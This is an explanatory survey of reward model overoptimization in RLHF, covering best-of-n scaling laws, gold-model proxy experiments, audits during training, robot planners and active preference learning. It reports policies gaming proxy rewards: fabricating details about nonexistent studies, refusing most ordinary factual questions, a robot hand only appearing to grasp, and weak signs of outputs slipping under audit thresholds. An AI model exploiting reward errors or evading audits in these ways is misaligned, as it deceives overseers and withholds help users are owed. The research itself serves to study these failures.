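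In the experiment, a small model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and a separate language model judged how harmless the replies were. With a strong reward model, there was little reason to smooth. With a weak one, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and smoothing reduced the damage but could not make the reward model informative. The effect was small, since harmlessness scores with the weak reward model stayed close to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 at every setting.

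The theory is less settled than the experiments. A 2025 analysis found best-of-n suboptimal at raising the average true reward when the reward model is accurate on typical outputs. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object that average true reward means little when raters only report which of two outputs they prefer. They measure the reward model by how often it misorders two ordinary outputs, and the resulting policy by its true win rate. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal. Too large an n still makes the policy worse, so they also propose a variant that keeps the selected outputs closer to the reference policy and has a guarantee that does not weaken as n grows. The win rate is the right target for a trainer who wants to beat the old model, but it ignores how good or bad an output is beyond its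 rank, which could matter for rare and dangerous outputs.

### What the selection would cost in human comparisons

A group of people could pick the best of n outputs in place of the reward model by running a knockout, comparing two outputs at a time and discarding the loser. Each comparison removes one output, so picking the winner takes n − 1 comparisons. No schedule can use fewer, because each of the other n − 1 outputs has to lose at least once.

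Best-of-16 thus takes 15 comparisons per prompt, and best-of-1,000 takes 999. The average nats per comparison fall as n grows, from 0.19 for a single comparison between two outputs to 0.006 for a knockout among 1,000. Reaching 20 nats on one prompt would take about 1.3 billion comparisons. At 5 seconds each, the time a slow Atari judgment took, one person would need about 200 years without a break.

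These figures assume raters who never err. If raters instead pick the better output 75.5% of the time, the rate estimated earlier for Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers, the output chosen from two is truly better than a fresh draw 58.5% of the time, down from 66.7%. In a knockout among 16, the best output wins all four rounds only 32% of the time. Deciding every match by a majority of 15 verdicts would recover most of that loss, but would take 225 judgments per prompt. The number of judgments needed might be higher still, because the late rounds set good outputs against each other, and raters find near-equals the hardest to tell apart.

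With a reward model, best-of-16 requires 16 scored samples per prompt and no new comparisons. The 162,000 comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected would have let people pick the best of 16 for 10,800 prompts, and each further prompt would have needed 15 more. A reward model fitted to the same comparisons can score samples for any number of prompts.

With human knockouts as the baseline, the effective query budget is the number of comparisons people would need for the same selections. Selecting the best of 16 on 162,000 prompts would take people 2.43 million comparisons, 15 times the number used to train the reward model. On the 506,000 prompts that Bai and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, it would take 7.6 million. Both figures assume that the reward model selects as well as the raters would. A weakness of this baseline is that the budget grows with every prompt added.

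### Bits learned and bits of selection

Best-of-16 selection moves the policy 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits, per prompt. Over 162,000 prompts, one for each of Bai and colleagues' comparisons, that adds up to about 430,000 bits. By the earlier estimate, the comparisons carried about 32,000 bits, about a thirteenth as much.

The gap doesn't depend on that estimate, since even perfect verdicts would have carried only 162,000 bits.

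When people choose each output by hand, they supply more information than the selection contains. A knockout among 16 outputs requires 15 answers, which must contain at least 4 bits to identify one output in 16, but the resulting selection is 2.65 bits. People must supply this information again for each new prompt.

A reward model instead applies one learned rule to every prompt, as with the bulleted lists in the earlier example. In one test, Beirami and colleagues used the negative of the output's length as the reward, so shorter answers scored higher. That rule fits in a few words, and writing it required no questions to raters. Best-of-16 with it would still move the policy by up to 1.84 nats on each prompt, and running ten times as many prompts would give ten times as much total selection.

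The 430,000 bits measure how far the outputs moved in the direction set by the reward model. The 32,000 bits are relevant to whether that direction is right, but they don't limit how far the outputs can move.

Reusing a reward model multiplies its mistakes as well as its good judgments. Suppose the reward model has learned the crowdworkers' liking for dead web links and always prefers a response with one, and the reference policy puts such a link in 5% of its responses. Best-of-16 would then return a response with a dead link 56% of the time, on every kind of prompt, including those no rater saw.

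## Experiments on optimizing against a limited number of comparisons

To find when further optimization stops helping, a trainer needs to check the reward model against another measure. Human raters could provide one, but the differences are small, and measuring them at many levels of optimization would take a very large number of judgments. Gao and colleagues instead used a larger reward model in place of the raters.

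### A reward model in place of the raters

Their stand-in, the gold reward model, was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, and whatever it scored higher counted as better. Language models from the GPT-3 family wrote pairs of answers to InstructGPT's prompts, and the gold model picked the winner of each pair. This produced 100,000 comparisons without any new human judgments. Gao and colleagues kept 10,000 of them for testing and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the other 90,000. (Two even smaller proxies did little better than guessing, so they left them out.)

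They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. They expressed gold scores in standard deviations, with the reference policy's average at zero.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n = 100 it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy's score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With n = 30,000 it picked a pothole, and the gold score was 0.55, higher than for the sponge. Scores on single prompts vary erratically like this, and a smooth curve appears only in the average over many prompts.

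### Where the gains peak

On average, the gold score rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues measured the distance as d = √KL, because the proxy's score grows roughly in proportion to it. They found that the gold score R follows one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

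Roughly, α is the policy's gain per unit of distance, and β is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at ln d = α/β − 1.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
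| KL divergence at the peak | α²/(4β²) | e^(2α/β − 2) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence where the whole gain has gone | 4 times the peak's | e², or about 7.4, times the peak's |

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at 4 nats, or n of about 150, where it is one standard deviation. At 16 nats, which takes about 24 million samples per prompt, the gain is zero. A better reward model that halved β would move the peak to 16 nats and double the peak gain.

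Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran n up to 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula still predicted the gold scores well. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixes the slope, but that version extrapolated much worse.

For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for every size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

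*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve for reinforcement learning also describes methods that use no reward model, such as direct preference optimization, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic in d.

Why does the gold score fall at all? Random noise in the proxy isn't enough. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the share of the proxy's gain that shows up in the gold score is

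Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy score is real, so the gold score would keep rising and never turn down. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the observed downturn to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy can learn to reward length and will keep doing so after the extra words have stopped helping.

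### How much more comparisons help

Training a 12-million-parameter proxy on more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, though α and β did not follow a clear pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. A proxy that gives each output a 50% chance of being preferred has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. Averaged over the proxy sizes, the loss was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 and did not improve the gold score, so the proxies needed more distinct comparisons rather than more training time.

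Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as small ones before they learned anything, although Gao and colleagues mention that some of their other results contradict this. The threshold is probably specific to this setting. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with 700 comparisons, but each robot had only one simple task to learn.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, went looking for the missing pattern in the number of comparisons. Their theory starts from a simple limit. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different outputs, and an output that no comparison touched looks average to the trainer. So the trainer can do no better than to find the best of those 2M. If the gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of 2M draws lies at most about σ√(2 ln 2M) above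 the mean. If only a share p of all outputs could answer a given prompt, 2M shrinks to 2pM. Combined with the ceiling on what K nats can gain, this gives

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The same bound holds when the labels are noisy. Aouad and colleagues also show that comparing every pair among √(2M) outputs comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound when K and M are large.

By this formula, increasing the policy's KL divergence beyond ln(1 + 2pM) nats can't raise the ceiling, and it risks optimizing for the proxy's mistakes. The table gives this limit for a few numbers of comparisons.

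| Comparisons | Limit in nats if every output suits every prompt (p = 1) | Limit in nats if one output in 1,000 does (p = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 | 0.8 |
| 162,000 (Bai and colleagues) | 12.7 | 5.8 |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 6.4 |
| 1,418,091 (Touvron and colleagues) | 14.9 | 8.0 |

Nobody knows p for a real dataset. The model also assumes that rewards are independent, so learning that one polite answer is good doesn't help predict the reward of another. The main strength of real reward models is that they generalize to outputs that raters never compared, so these limits are a poor guide to the settings of a real training run.

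The prediction about growth still fits the data well. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in ln M explained 99.0%, which is too small a difference to tell which fits better. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured √(ln M).

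On such a curve, the last doubling, from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons, adds about three quarters as much as the doubling from 600 to 1,200 but requires 250 times as many additional comparisons.

The comparisons came in blocks of 300 per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts, and the curve doesn't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more prompts. Finding each peak also required the gold model's scores, which a trainer working with people would have to replace with further human judgments.

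Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the proxy's gain is real. They used "rent", the economists' term for income that no real value backs, for the proxy reward that the gold reward doesn't back. Their policies had 1 to 2 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The gold score was the average of two reward models with 8 billion parameters each. With best-of-64, a pressure of only 3.2 nats, the unbacked share of the proxy's gain was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000.

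### Why nats cannot compare methods

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the reference policy than best-of-n, as measured by KL divergence, both before it reaches a given gain and before it loses that gain. Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, and its KL divergence grows only with ln n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from a policy that earlier steps have changed, and without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

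Much of that movement may have nothing to do with the reward. Suppose that training gives a policy ten harmless habits, such as always opening with "Sure" where the reference policy wrote "Certainly" half the time. Each habit adds ln 2 nats of KL divergence, so together they add 6.9 nats without changing the score. Best-of-n would need n of about 2,800 to move as far, and all of that movement would go toward raising the score.

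Stiennon and colleagues had also found that, at equal reward, their PPO summarizers had moved further from the reference policy than best-of-n had. Their two final PPO policies were 18 and 14 nats from it, while best-of-512 is only 5.2 nats away.

In the runs by Wang and colleagues, reinforcement learning moved policies much further than best-of-n did with a similar number of scored samples. For each policy, they drew 256 samples on each of 1,000 prompts, or 256,000 scored samples, and best-of-256 moved the policy at most 4.5 nats. Their reinforcement learning runs used 307,200 scored samples and ended between 112 and 261 nats away on average, depending on the policy and the proxy. Best-of-n would need around 10⁴⁹ samples per prompt to move 112 nats.

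Even at the same distance of 4 nats, the two methods gave different results. Across the four combinations of policy and proxy, the unbacked share of the gain ranged from 24% to 37% under best-of-n and from −14% to 45% under reinforcement learning. A negative share means that the gold score rose more than the proxy's. The uncertainty on the reinforcement learning figures, about ten percentage points either way, is not enough to explain their spread.

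The proxy's score works better as a common scale. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against it, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning still started with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores, but its gold score reached a higher peak.

Measuring distance in nats is still useful within a single method. In the same experiments, the gold score depended only on how far reinforcement learning had moved the policy, whatever the size of the KL penalty. A heavier penalty acted like stopping early. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

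### Splitting human comparisons in half

Bai and colleagues' split-data test, described earlier, used real human verdicts, the roughly 140,000 comparisons from their first two tranches.

The experiment covered seven policy sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. One set of runs trained every policy against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and another trained each policy against a reward model of its own size. In every case, the reward models trained on the two halves of the comparisons agreed early on. They diverged after about 150,000 training samples, or only about two scored samples for each of the roughly 70,000 comparisons in one half. Larger reward models were more robust to optimization than smaller ones.

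Since the two halves can share mistakes, the point where their scores diverge is better read as the latest point at which overfitting to one half begins. Results before that point may still be unsound.

A single run can also optimize a policy too much for one goal and too little for another. Earlier in the project, Bai and colleagues compared a policy's scores with those of the comparison data. Its harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the data, where the reward model had few training examples, while its helpfulness scores were still in the middle. They concluded that they had overoptimized the policy for harmlessness and probably underoptimized it for helpfulness.

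### Checking a few outputs during training

By the end of the reinforcement learning runs by Wang and colleagues, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score. The gold score mostly levelled off without falling, which they attribute to the KL penalty. In one run, the gold score peaked at step 370 of 600, after about 190,000 scored samples.

Policies learned different behaviors from a Qwen proxy and a Llama proxy, although the two proxies were matched for accuracy, at 79.8% each, and trained on the same pool of comparisons. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of questions about studies, laws and towns that do not exist. Policies trained against the Llama proxy did so much less often, but they left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the policy, up from 10% and 21% before training. They usually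 explained how to look up the answer instead. A proxy's accuracy on ordinary comparisons therefore does little to predict which of its mistakes a policy will exploit.

Wang and colleagues then used the gold model to audit some outputs during training. An audited output received its gold score instead of its proxy score, minus a penalty if the proxy score exceeded the gold score by more than a set tolerance. They compared rare audits with large penalties to frequent audits with small ones, keeping the expected penalty the same. Two language models not used in training judged the final policies against the reference policy.

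| Audits | Outputs audited, of 307,200 | Win rate against the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 66.6% |
| 2% of outputs, fine of 50 | About 6,100 | 67.2% |
| 5%, fine of 20 | About 15,400 | 70.9% |
| 5%, no fine | About 15,400 | 68.0% |
| 20%, fine of 5 | About 61,400 | 71.4% |
| Outputs on which two proxies disagreed most | About 25,200 | 73.1% |
| Every output, no fine | 307,200 | 75.7% |

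Frequent audits with light penalties beat rare audits with heavy ones, by about 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate. Heavy penalties may have done worse partly because a few heavily penalized outputs dominated the training updates. Auditing outputs on which two proxies disagreed gained about as much per audit as auditing at random. Under these targeted audits, slightly more outputs than expected fell just below the level of disagreement that triggered an audit, which is weak evidence of evasion.

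Auditing 5% of the outputs in this experiment took 15,400 gold scores, about five times the number of comparisons used to train the proxy (3,000). The same scores could have labelled 7,700 more pairs, more than tripling the training data. The experiment did not test this alternative, so it is unclear whether auditing is the better use of the scores. An audit also requires a score on a fixed scale, which is harder to get from a person than a choice between two outputs.

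The penalty on unusual outputs that Yu and colleagues added to best-of-n needs no labels. For one school mathematics problem, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first among 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. For another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th to first.

The network behind the penalty was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested on harder problems from MATH-500. Accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 11.5% and fell to 8.5% at n = 512. With the penalty added, it peaked at 12.3% and ended at 10.1%. The penalty limited the damage from the weak reward model, but ignoring that model and choosing the most ordinary answer did better still, with a peak of 13.6% and a final accuracy of 11.9%.

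The penalty depends on the network's prediction errors, so a network that predicts too well stops being useful. The versions with the lowest prediction error gave lower final accuracy than simpler ones.

### Overoptimization in robot planners

Robots that plan by searching against a learned reward have the same problem, with far fewer labels. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied simulated robots whose planner starts from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. At each step, the planner draws 256 noisy variations of the next 20 actions, scores each sequence with the reward model, averages the sequences with more weight on those that scored higher, and carries out the first action of the average. A temperature setting controls how strongly the average favours the top scores. Because the robots are simulated, the true reward is available for checking.

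On a drawer-opening task, the imitating policy alone earned a true return of 898. With a reward model trained on 500 synthetic labels, gentle search earned 707 and hard search 504, and the drawer stayed shut in 9 of 20 runs. With 2,000 labels, hard search earned 948, more than the imitating policy. The extra labels did not help on a plate-sliding task, where hard search earned 436 with 500 labels and 319 with 2,000, while the imitating policy alone earned 1,111.

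Human labels gave the worst results. One of the two researchers judged 300 pairs of drawer clips without knowing which clip was better, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs where they picked a winner. The resulting reward model predicted held-out labels more accurately than any other in the study, but under hard search the drawer never opened in 20 runs, and the return fell to 216, 76% below that of the imitating policy.

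The trouble seems to come from the 55 pairs that the researcher could not tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose replaced the labels with the true order of all 300 pairs, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they used the true order of only the pairs the researcher had decided, it never opened the drawer. Dropping 55 random pairs instead did not have this effect. The planner has to choose between nearly equal options, which people tend to call ties. Developers who discard ties, as InstructGPT's did, may be throwing away the comparisons that matter most under hard optimization.

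Within each task, the true return followed nearly the same curve as best-of-n in language models, a·d − b·d² with d = √KL. On two walking tasks with crowdsourced labels, it peaked at a KL of around 1 to 1.4 nats. On the drawer task, the initial slope rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of labels and turned positive at about 1,200 labels. With fewer labels, any search lowered the true return. A curve fitted to one way of weighting the 256 candidate variations also roughly predicted the results of another. Both methods only reweight the same candidates, which may be why KL was comparable between them, although it isn't between best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

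The usual check on a reward model gave no warning. The drawer model with 500 labels had 88% accuracy on held-out pairs, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the variations that the planner was choosing among. Bakshi and Bose therefore ranked 100 extra pairs of the planner's own variations and set the strength of the search by how often the reward model agreed. With the simulator's true reward doing the ranking, the planner kept 86% to 94% of the imitating policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks. (Spending part of the label budget on the planner's own behaviour helped even more.)

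### Errors that the raters make themselves

In the experiments with a gold model, that model's preferences are correct by definition. The experiments therefore measure how far a proxy drifts from its labeller, but not how far the labeller is from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. Their example is a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The raters preferred clips in which the hand seemed to succeed, so a reward model that matched their judgments perfectly would still have rewarded the hand for only appearing to grasp the ball.

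In the 2023 version of their paper, Gao and colleagues add that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Similar models are likely to make similar mistakes, and a mistake that both make produces no gap between them.

Wang and colleagues guarded against this by checking their gold score with language models from other families, which agreed with it on 85% to 87% of the pairs they decided. That makes a quirk of one model family less likely to drive the results, but it does not rule out mistakes that language models share with each other or with people. The benchmarks used by Yu and colleagues avoid the problem because their answers are known, but they involve no raters.

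Of these studies, only the robot study has both human labels and an independent measure of success, and it gives a small example of a rater's errors going unnoticed. Bakshi and Bose repeated their 100-pair check with a researcher ranking the pairs. When that researcher had also supplied the reward model's training labels, the check wrongly indicated that the reward model was reliable, and the drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs. When the other researcher ranked the pairs, the planner barely searched and the drawer opened in all 10 runs. Ties explain part of the difference, since correcting for them raised the first researcher's result to 10 of 10 as well.

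## Experiments on getting more from each comparison

A trainer with a limited number of comparisons can still choose which outputs to show raters and when. Better choices raise the effective query budget, which is the number of comparisons a baseline method would need to get the same result. Nearly all the experiments that measure this budget replace the raters with a model, as the gold-model experiments did.

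### 20,000 choices against 200,000

At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters. In place of human raters, they used a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored two responses to a prompt, used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the difference in scores into a probability of preferring each response, and chose one at random according to those probabilities. It made one choice for each of 200,000 training prompts, which covered writing, coding, mathematics and many other subjects.

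They compared four algorithms:

- Offline RLHF collects every choice on the starting model's responses, fits a reward model, and then trains the policy.
- Periodic RLHF stops every 25,600 choices and trains a new reward model and a new policy on everything collected so far. The new policy writes the next responses.
- Online RLHF adjusts both models slightly after every 64 choices.
- Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF, but also estimates how unsure the reward model is and uses that to pick which two responses to show.

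Online training had a known problem: the policy would improve for a while and then collapse. In these algorithms the policy's update raises the probability of a response in proportion to p − ½, where p is the reward model's estimate that a rater would choose that response over another. Adding a small positive constant to p − ½ prevented the collapse. (The KL penalty is unusual too. It holds the policy near a running average of its own recent versions, which limits how fast the policy moves but lets its distance from the starting model keep growing.)

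The experiments measured the win rate against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts, with the same simulator as judge. Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what offline RLHF achieved with 200,000, a reduction of more than tenfold. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier methods for choosing comparisons had reduced the number needed by a factor of two to five.

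Offline RLHF is a weak baseline because its raters never compare responses from the trained policy. All five published training runs counted earlier collected at least some comparisons of such responses. Periodic RLHF is closer to what those developers did, and it also beat offline RLHF by a wide margin, so the saving over common practice is smaller than tenfold.

The count of 20,000 also leaves out some queries. Developers tuned all four algorithms by trial and error, using 1,000 prompts set aside for this. The offline run saved a checkpoint every 160 batches and kept the one with the highest win rate on those prompts. Over 200,000 choices, that meant about 20 checkpoints and some 20,000 extra judgments. Each judgment returned a probability, which is more informative than a choice.

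### Choosing which pair to show

For each prompt, the information-directed algorithm draws 16 responses from the current policy, which makes 120 possible pairs. Its reward model includes 100 small extra networks, each with a different random initialization. Each network predicts the probability that a rater would choose the first response of a pair over the second. The networks agree when past choices have made the likely preference clear, and otherwise tend to differ. The algorithm shows raters the pair whose 100 predictions have the largest variance.

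Choosing pairs on which the networks disagree is different from choosing close contests. If every network gives the first option in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, the variance is zero, and the rater's answer would be random and give the trainer no information. If half the networks predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16, and the answer carries about 0.53 bits of information about which half is right.

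One prompt asked whether a remark about getting water from vegetables was positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

Researchers disagree about whether this is the best rule. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same people, describes an experiment that trained only a reward model and used it to pick the best of 100 responses from a fixed language model. The variance rule performed worse than double Thompson sampling, which draws two of the reward model's possible versions at random and shows the rater the response each version scores highest. The researchers attribute this to the variance rule's tendency to waste some choices on refining the score of a response already known to be poor. The 2026 algorithm may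 have less of this problem because its candidates come from a policy that keeps improving.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, look for pairs of answers with a large predicted gap in quality. They had 30 open-weight language models answer each prompt, and a judge model compared one selected pair. With as little as one-sixth of the labels, their method matched or beat standard ways of picking pairs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues instead for asking about near-ties, because they are the most ambiguous pairs.

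Both could be right for their own purposes. Near-ties help a reward model rank similar outputs, which mattered a great deal for the robot planners, while large gaps give a policy a clear direction. But real raters are close to guessing on near-ties, so the performance of a rule that selects them could drop more when people replace the simulator.

A bad rule for choosing which answers to compare can waste nearly all its queries. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with three possible answers, one worth 1 and two worth 0. An existing algorithm favours answers whose value is uncertain relative to the best one, then compares two answers drawn from its own policy. If the first comparison involves only the worthless answers, which has a 4 in 9 chance, the algorithm may go on comparing them with each other,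 which never reveals how either compares with the good one. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays far from the best one for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as the KL penalty shrinks. They instead propose drawing one answer from the current policy and one from the previous policy. The proof covers a small fixed set of answers, so it doesn't show how often this failure occurs in a language model.

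### The projection to a billion

Asghari and colleagues also projected that 1 million choices with their algorithm would match 1 billion with offline RLHF. To get there, they fitted each algorithm's win rate w after n choices with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

where a and b are fitted separately for each algorithm. The win rate is 50% when n = a. After that, every tenfold increase in choices divides the remaining loss rate by the same factor, 10^b.

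Setting two such curves equal gives the number of offline choices that match a given number of online ones:

n_offline = a_offline · (n_online / a_online)^(b_online / b_offline)

The two published pairs, 20,000 with 200,000 and 1 million with 1 billion, imply a ratio of about 2.2 between the exponents. On these curves, the gain is roughly 10-fold at 20,000 choices, 150-fold at 200,000 and 1,000-fold at 1 million.

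Only the first of those is a measurement. The offline data stop at 200,000 choices, and matching the online algorithm at that number would take about 30 million offline choices. The billion is 5,000 times the size of the offline data and about 700 times the number of comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2-Chat.

The result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, in which both win rates approach 100%. If offline RLHF levels off lower, it will never catch up, and the gain has no finite value. If the online algorithm levels off first, the gain could stop growing. Aouad and colleagues found that the best gold score from M comparisons grows as √(ln M), which is slower than the growth in this curve. If offline RLHF follows that pattern, even a billion choices would not be enough for it to catch up.

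The simulator makes the task easier than it would be with real raters, and more data would not reveal this. Unlike those of real raters, its choices follow exactly the formula that the reward model assumes and come from one fixed set of preferences. The simulator also judged the win rate, so if its judgments are biased, a policy can raise its win rate by exploiting the bias.

### What the saving costs in scored samples

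To get each choice from the simulator, the online algorithm draws 16 responses to a prompt. After updating the reward model, it draws 16 responses to a second prompt, uses the reward model to find the highest and lowest scorers, and trains the policy on those pairs without any further choices from the simulator. That makes about 32 scored samples per choice, though the number of scores is nearer 48 because the reward model scores the first 16 again after its update. The offline algorithm trains on two responses per prompt.

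| Algorithm | Choices | Scored samples per choice | Scored samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 200,000 | About 2 | 400,000 |
| Information-directed | 20,000 | About 32 | 640,000 |
| Information-directed | 200,000 | About 32 | 6.4 million |
| Information-directed, projected | 1 million | About 32 | 32 million |
| Offline, projected | 1 billion | About 2 | 2 billion |

The new algorithm matched the offline result with a tenth of the choices and about 1.6 times the scored samples. The other methods also use more scored samples to reduce the number of choices. Melikidze and colleagues generated and scored 30 responses for each pair they labelled, and Dwaracherla and colleagues generated 100. The ratio of 32 scored samples per choice is about twice that of the Reddit summarizer and well above those of the later chat assistants.

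### The gain from repeated rounds

Part of the DeepMind saving comes from asking about the current policy's outputs, whichever pair the algorithm chooses. Gao and colleagues had predicted how much this should help, starting from their curve for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β ln d). Suppose a trainer covers the distance d in k rounds instead of one run, and collects new comparisons and fits a new reward model before each. Each round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), so k rounds together gain

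d(α − β ln d) + β · d · ln k

The last term is the benefit of the extra rounds. With invented values of α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and d = 5, a single run gains 0.70 standard deviations and four rounds gain 1.39. Going from 4 rounds to 16 adds another 0.69, but requires twelve more rounds of labelling, compared with three more for going from 1 to 4.

The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so each new reward model has to be as good as the first. If that takes as many new comparisons each time, k rounds need k times as many comparisons for a gain that grows only with ln k. The formula also assumes that the distances add up, which requires each round to start where the last one ended. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds are very short. Adding rounds doesn't reduce the errors that α captures, such as random noise in the reward model.

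Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a small policy of 410 million parameters, with a gold model as the rater and 1,000 new comparisons per round, in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. After one round, the policy's gold score fell below zero once it had moved about 200 nats from the reference policy. After four rounds, the score stayed positive at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

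Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far gave the best results. But a reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round model, which was trained on 1,000 too. So fresh comparisons help even when the number used for training stays the same, although earlier rounds had shaped the policy that wrote the outputs.

The experiment gives less support to the way the formula adds up distances. Policies that restarted from the reference policy in each round did best. Those that continued from the previous round's policy had often already overoptimized and didn't recover. Their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

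### Adding prompts without adding comparisons

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200,000 prompts for training the policy, which adds scored samples but leaves the reward model unchanged. The reward score rose steadily, while results on mathematics and coding tests improved quickly and then flattened, as one would expect if scored samples carry no new information about the raters. Asghari and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that current RLHF improves little even with much more preference data, but this experiment added prompts, not preference data.

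Hou and colleagues found that more training data improved the reward model. They used 11,000 mathematics questions with 5 to 40 solutions each, and measured how well the model picked the best of 4 or 64 answers. Performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions. For the same total amount of data, adding questions helped more than adding solutions to the same ones. The labels marked solutions as right or wrong, so the result may not carry over to human comparisons, but it suggests that a limited number of labels is better spread over many prompts.

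*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that adding prompts to raise the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% lowered performance. The paper attributes the drop to a shortage of good prompts.

### Labelling what the policy is going to produce

Raters who judge the current policy's outputs may still not see the outputs that further training will make common. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer who has a cheap automatic judge and can afford a few expert labels to correct it before training begins. Each label rates a single output rather than comparing outputs.

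If the judge overrates something that the starting model rarely writes, labels on ordinary outputs will almost never reveal it, but training will push the model toward it. Envelope sampling considers every possible true reward that is reasonably close to the judge's. For each output, it takes the highest probability that a policy trained on any of those rewards would give that output, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. In practice, the developer can train a policy against the uncorrected judge, draw outputs from it, and keep the rare ones more often than the common ones.

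They tested this on trivia questions where the user suggests a wrong answer and the judge rewards agreeing with the user. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's. It was wrong 3.1% of the time at first, and optimizing against the uncorrected judge raised that to 37.7%.

| Source of the labelled answers | Error after 256 labels | Labels needed to cover every answer |
|---|---|---|
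| Starting model | 33.5% | More than 14,000 |
| Model optimized against the judge | 4.8% | About 1,055 |
| Envelope sampling | 2.1% | About 450 |

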